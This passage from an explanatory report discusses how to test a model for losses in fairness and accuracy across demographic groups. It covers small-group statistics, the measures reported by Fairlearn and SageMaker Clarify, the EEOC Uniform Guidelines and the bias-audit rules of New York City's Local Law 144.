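If a group is below the minimum, the college could pool several years of students, as long as the course, the application form and the marking stayed much the same. It should run both models on every year's students and check that the results are similar across years. Merging several small groups into an "other" category is riskier, because a loss in one group can cancel a gain in another. If the college collects new data instead, it should decide in advance how much. Checking after every batch and stopping at the first acceptable result makes the college more likely to conclude wrongly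 that the model has not got worse for the group.

The college must also decide how large a loss is serious. A 5-point accuracy drop means 450 more wrong answers in group A but only 50 in group B, although the average member's risk of a wrong answer rises by the same amount in both. A limit on the number of wrong answers would therefore allow a much larger accuracy drop in B than in A, whereas a limit in percentage points would allow the same drop in each. If rejecting capable students is the worse mistake, the false negative share needs its own, tighter limit.

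The last choice is between differences and ratios. Suppose a model accepts 90% of group A and 80% of group B. The parity ratio is 0.89, which passes the four-fifths threshold, but the model rejects B's members twice as often, at 20% against 10%. The difference is 10 points for both acceptances and rejections, though differences can look harmless when both groups' rates are tiny, as in *FairLens*. The college should publish the difference, the ratio and the rates themselves, and decide beforehand whether it will judge the model by the difference or the ratio.

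### Groups too small to measure

Suppose the college also has a group C with 12 members. The original model got ten of them right. The changed model got eight of those ten right and no others, so accuracy fell from 83% to 67%. A difference of two answers could easily be chance.

The report should keep group C's row, give the counts and mark the result "too few to measure", not "no significant difference". The college could then examine the two flipped decisions or ask other colleges that use the same model for their results. The report should also give the largest gap between groups with and without group C.

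A group below the minimum size is still worth testing. The college needs the minimum size to rule out a serious loss, but it can detect a very large loss in a much smaller group. A 24-point drop was statistically significant with only 50 people.

If the college dropped group C without saying so, readers couldn't tell whether the model treated C well or nobody had checked. The largest gap and the worst group's accuracy might also look better, even though no prediction had changed. A college that can quietly drop small groups also has less reason to collect data on them.

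Privacy is a better reason to withhold a row, because results for 12 people might reveal what happened to one of them. Zaccour and colleagues describe adding random noise to the published counts as an alternative. Changing the counts by a few people would hardly affect group B's row, but it would make group C's useless. If the college withholds the row, it should say so and explain why.

### What the toolkits report

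Fairlearn's single-number functions can hide most of what an evaluator needs. In the documentation's example of 18 invented people, they return a demographic parity gap of 0.25 and an equalized odds gap of 1.0, the largest possible. The same data are easier to interpret when broken down by group.

| Group | People | Selection rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 75% | 25% |
| b | 6 | 50% | 67% |
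| c | 8 | 50% | 38% |

Groups b and c have equal selection rates but very different accuracies, and the group with the highest selection rate has the lowest accuracy. The equalized odds gap of 1.0 depends on just three people. The model selected both members of group a with negative labels and rejected the only member of group b with a negative label.

Fairlearn's MetricFrame tool produces tables like this one for whichever measures the user chooses. The college can use it for most of its report, but would have to multiply Fairlearn's false positive rate by (1 − base rate) to get the false positive share.

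SageMaker Clarify, Amazon's tool, includes an accuracy difference in its standard measures. The user names one group as favoured and the other as disfavoured, and Clarify subtracts the disfavoured group's rate from the favoured group's. Its parity ratio can therefore be above 1, unlike Fairlearn's. Ten of Clarify's measures compare two groups using only the four counts for each. The table applies these ten to the college's changed model, ignoring signs.

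| Clarify measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in positive proportions | Selection rates | 0 |
| Disparate impact | Selection rates, as a ratio | 1 (equal) |
| Difference in conditional acceptance | Positive labels per positive prediction | 0 |
| Difference in conditional rejection | Negative labels per negative prediction | 0 |
| Treatment equality | False positives per false negative | 0 |
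| Accuracy difference | Accuracy | 24 points |
| Recall difference | True positive rates | 30 points |
| Specificity difference | True negative rates | 20 points |
| Difference in acceptance rates | Share of those accepted who would pass | 30 points |
| Difference in rejection rates | Share of those rejected who would fail | 20 points |

The first five measures show no difference between the groups. Three of them use true labels, but they compare only totals, so group B's extra false positives and false negatives still cancel out. The names are also easy to misread. For example, the "difference in acceptance rates" is not a difference in selection rates.

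All ten would miss a loss that the groups shared equally, so a Clarify user also needs each group's accuracy under both models.

### What employment rules require

The best-known US rules on testing hiring tools by group, the EEOC's Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, are about selection rates. They are the source of the four-fifths rule, but a ratio of selection rates below four-fifths may not count as adverse impact if it is based on small numbers and isn't statistically significant. A ratio above four-fifths may count if the difference is both statistically and practically significant. If the numbers are too small to be reliable, agencies may consider results from a longer period or from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere.

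Under the Guidelines, agencies may infer adverse impact from an employer's failure to keep the required data if a group is under-represented in the job.

Under the Guidelines, a procedure with adverse impact counts as discriminatory unless the employer validates it, for instance by showing that it predicts job performance. Evidence about prediction therefore matters mainly after selection rates show adverse impact. The selection rates of a hiring tool that behaved like the college's changed model probably wouldn't show it.

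The Guidelines may soon be rescinded. In July 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which writes the rules for federal hiring, removed references to them from its regulations, citing the Justice Department's opinion. In October, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal to rescind the Guidelines had gone to the White House for review.

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) prohibits employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates a selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest one. For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category that scores above the median, and neither calculation involves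 accuracy.

An auditor may leave out the ratio for any category with less than 2% of the data. In the city's first worked example, which has about 2,600 applicants, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women. Their ratio is 0.789, the only one below 0.8, and one more selection would raise it to about 0.90. These women are 0.7% of the applicants, so the auditor could leave their ratio out. The auditor would still have to publish their number, their selection rate and a justification for the exclusion, so readers could work out the missing ratio.

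But a percentage cut-off is a poor guide to precision. In the city's second example, four of the 168 applicants are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. They make up 2.4% of the data, so the auditor has to include them. Three of the four score above the median, and their rate of 75% ties with that of Hispanic men as the highest. If the fourth had scored above the median, the highest rate would have been 100%, and the ratio for Hispanic men would have fallen from 1.00 to 0.75. Yet in an audit of 100,000 people, the auditor could leave out a category of 1,900.

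The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, has set no standard for statistical significance, according to its *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). Employers with too little data may use test data or pool their records with other employers', even if they hire for different kinds of job. Pooling different jobs could produce misleading totals, as pooling Berkeley's departments did. The law doesn't require an employer to act on a bad result, though other discrimination laws may.

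The New York State Comptroller called enforcement of the law "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The law takes its categories from a federal form, the EEO-1 report, and the EEOC (2026) has proposed ending its workforce reporting requirements. If it does, the city may have to define the categories itself.

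The audit requirements are a minimum, and DCWP allows auditors to add explanation. An employer could therefore publish accuracy by group next to the required ratios, but it would know job performance only for the people it hired.
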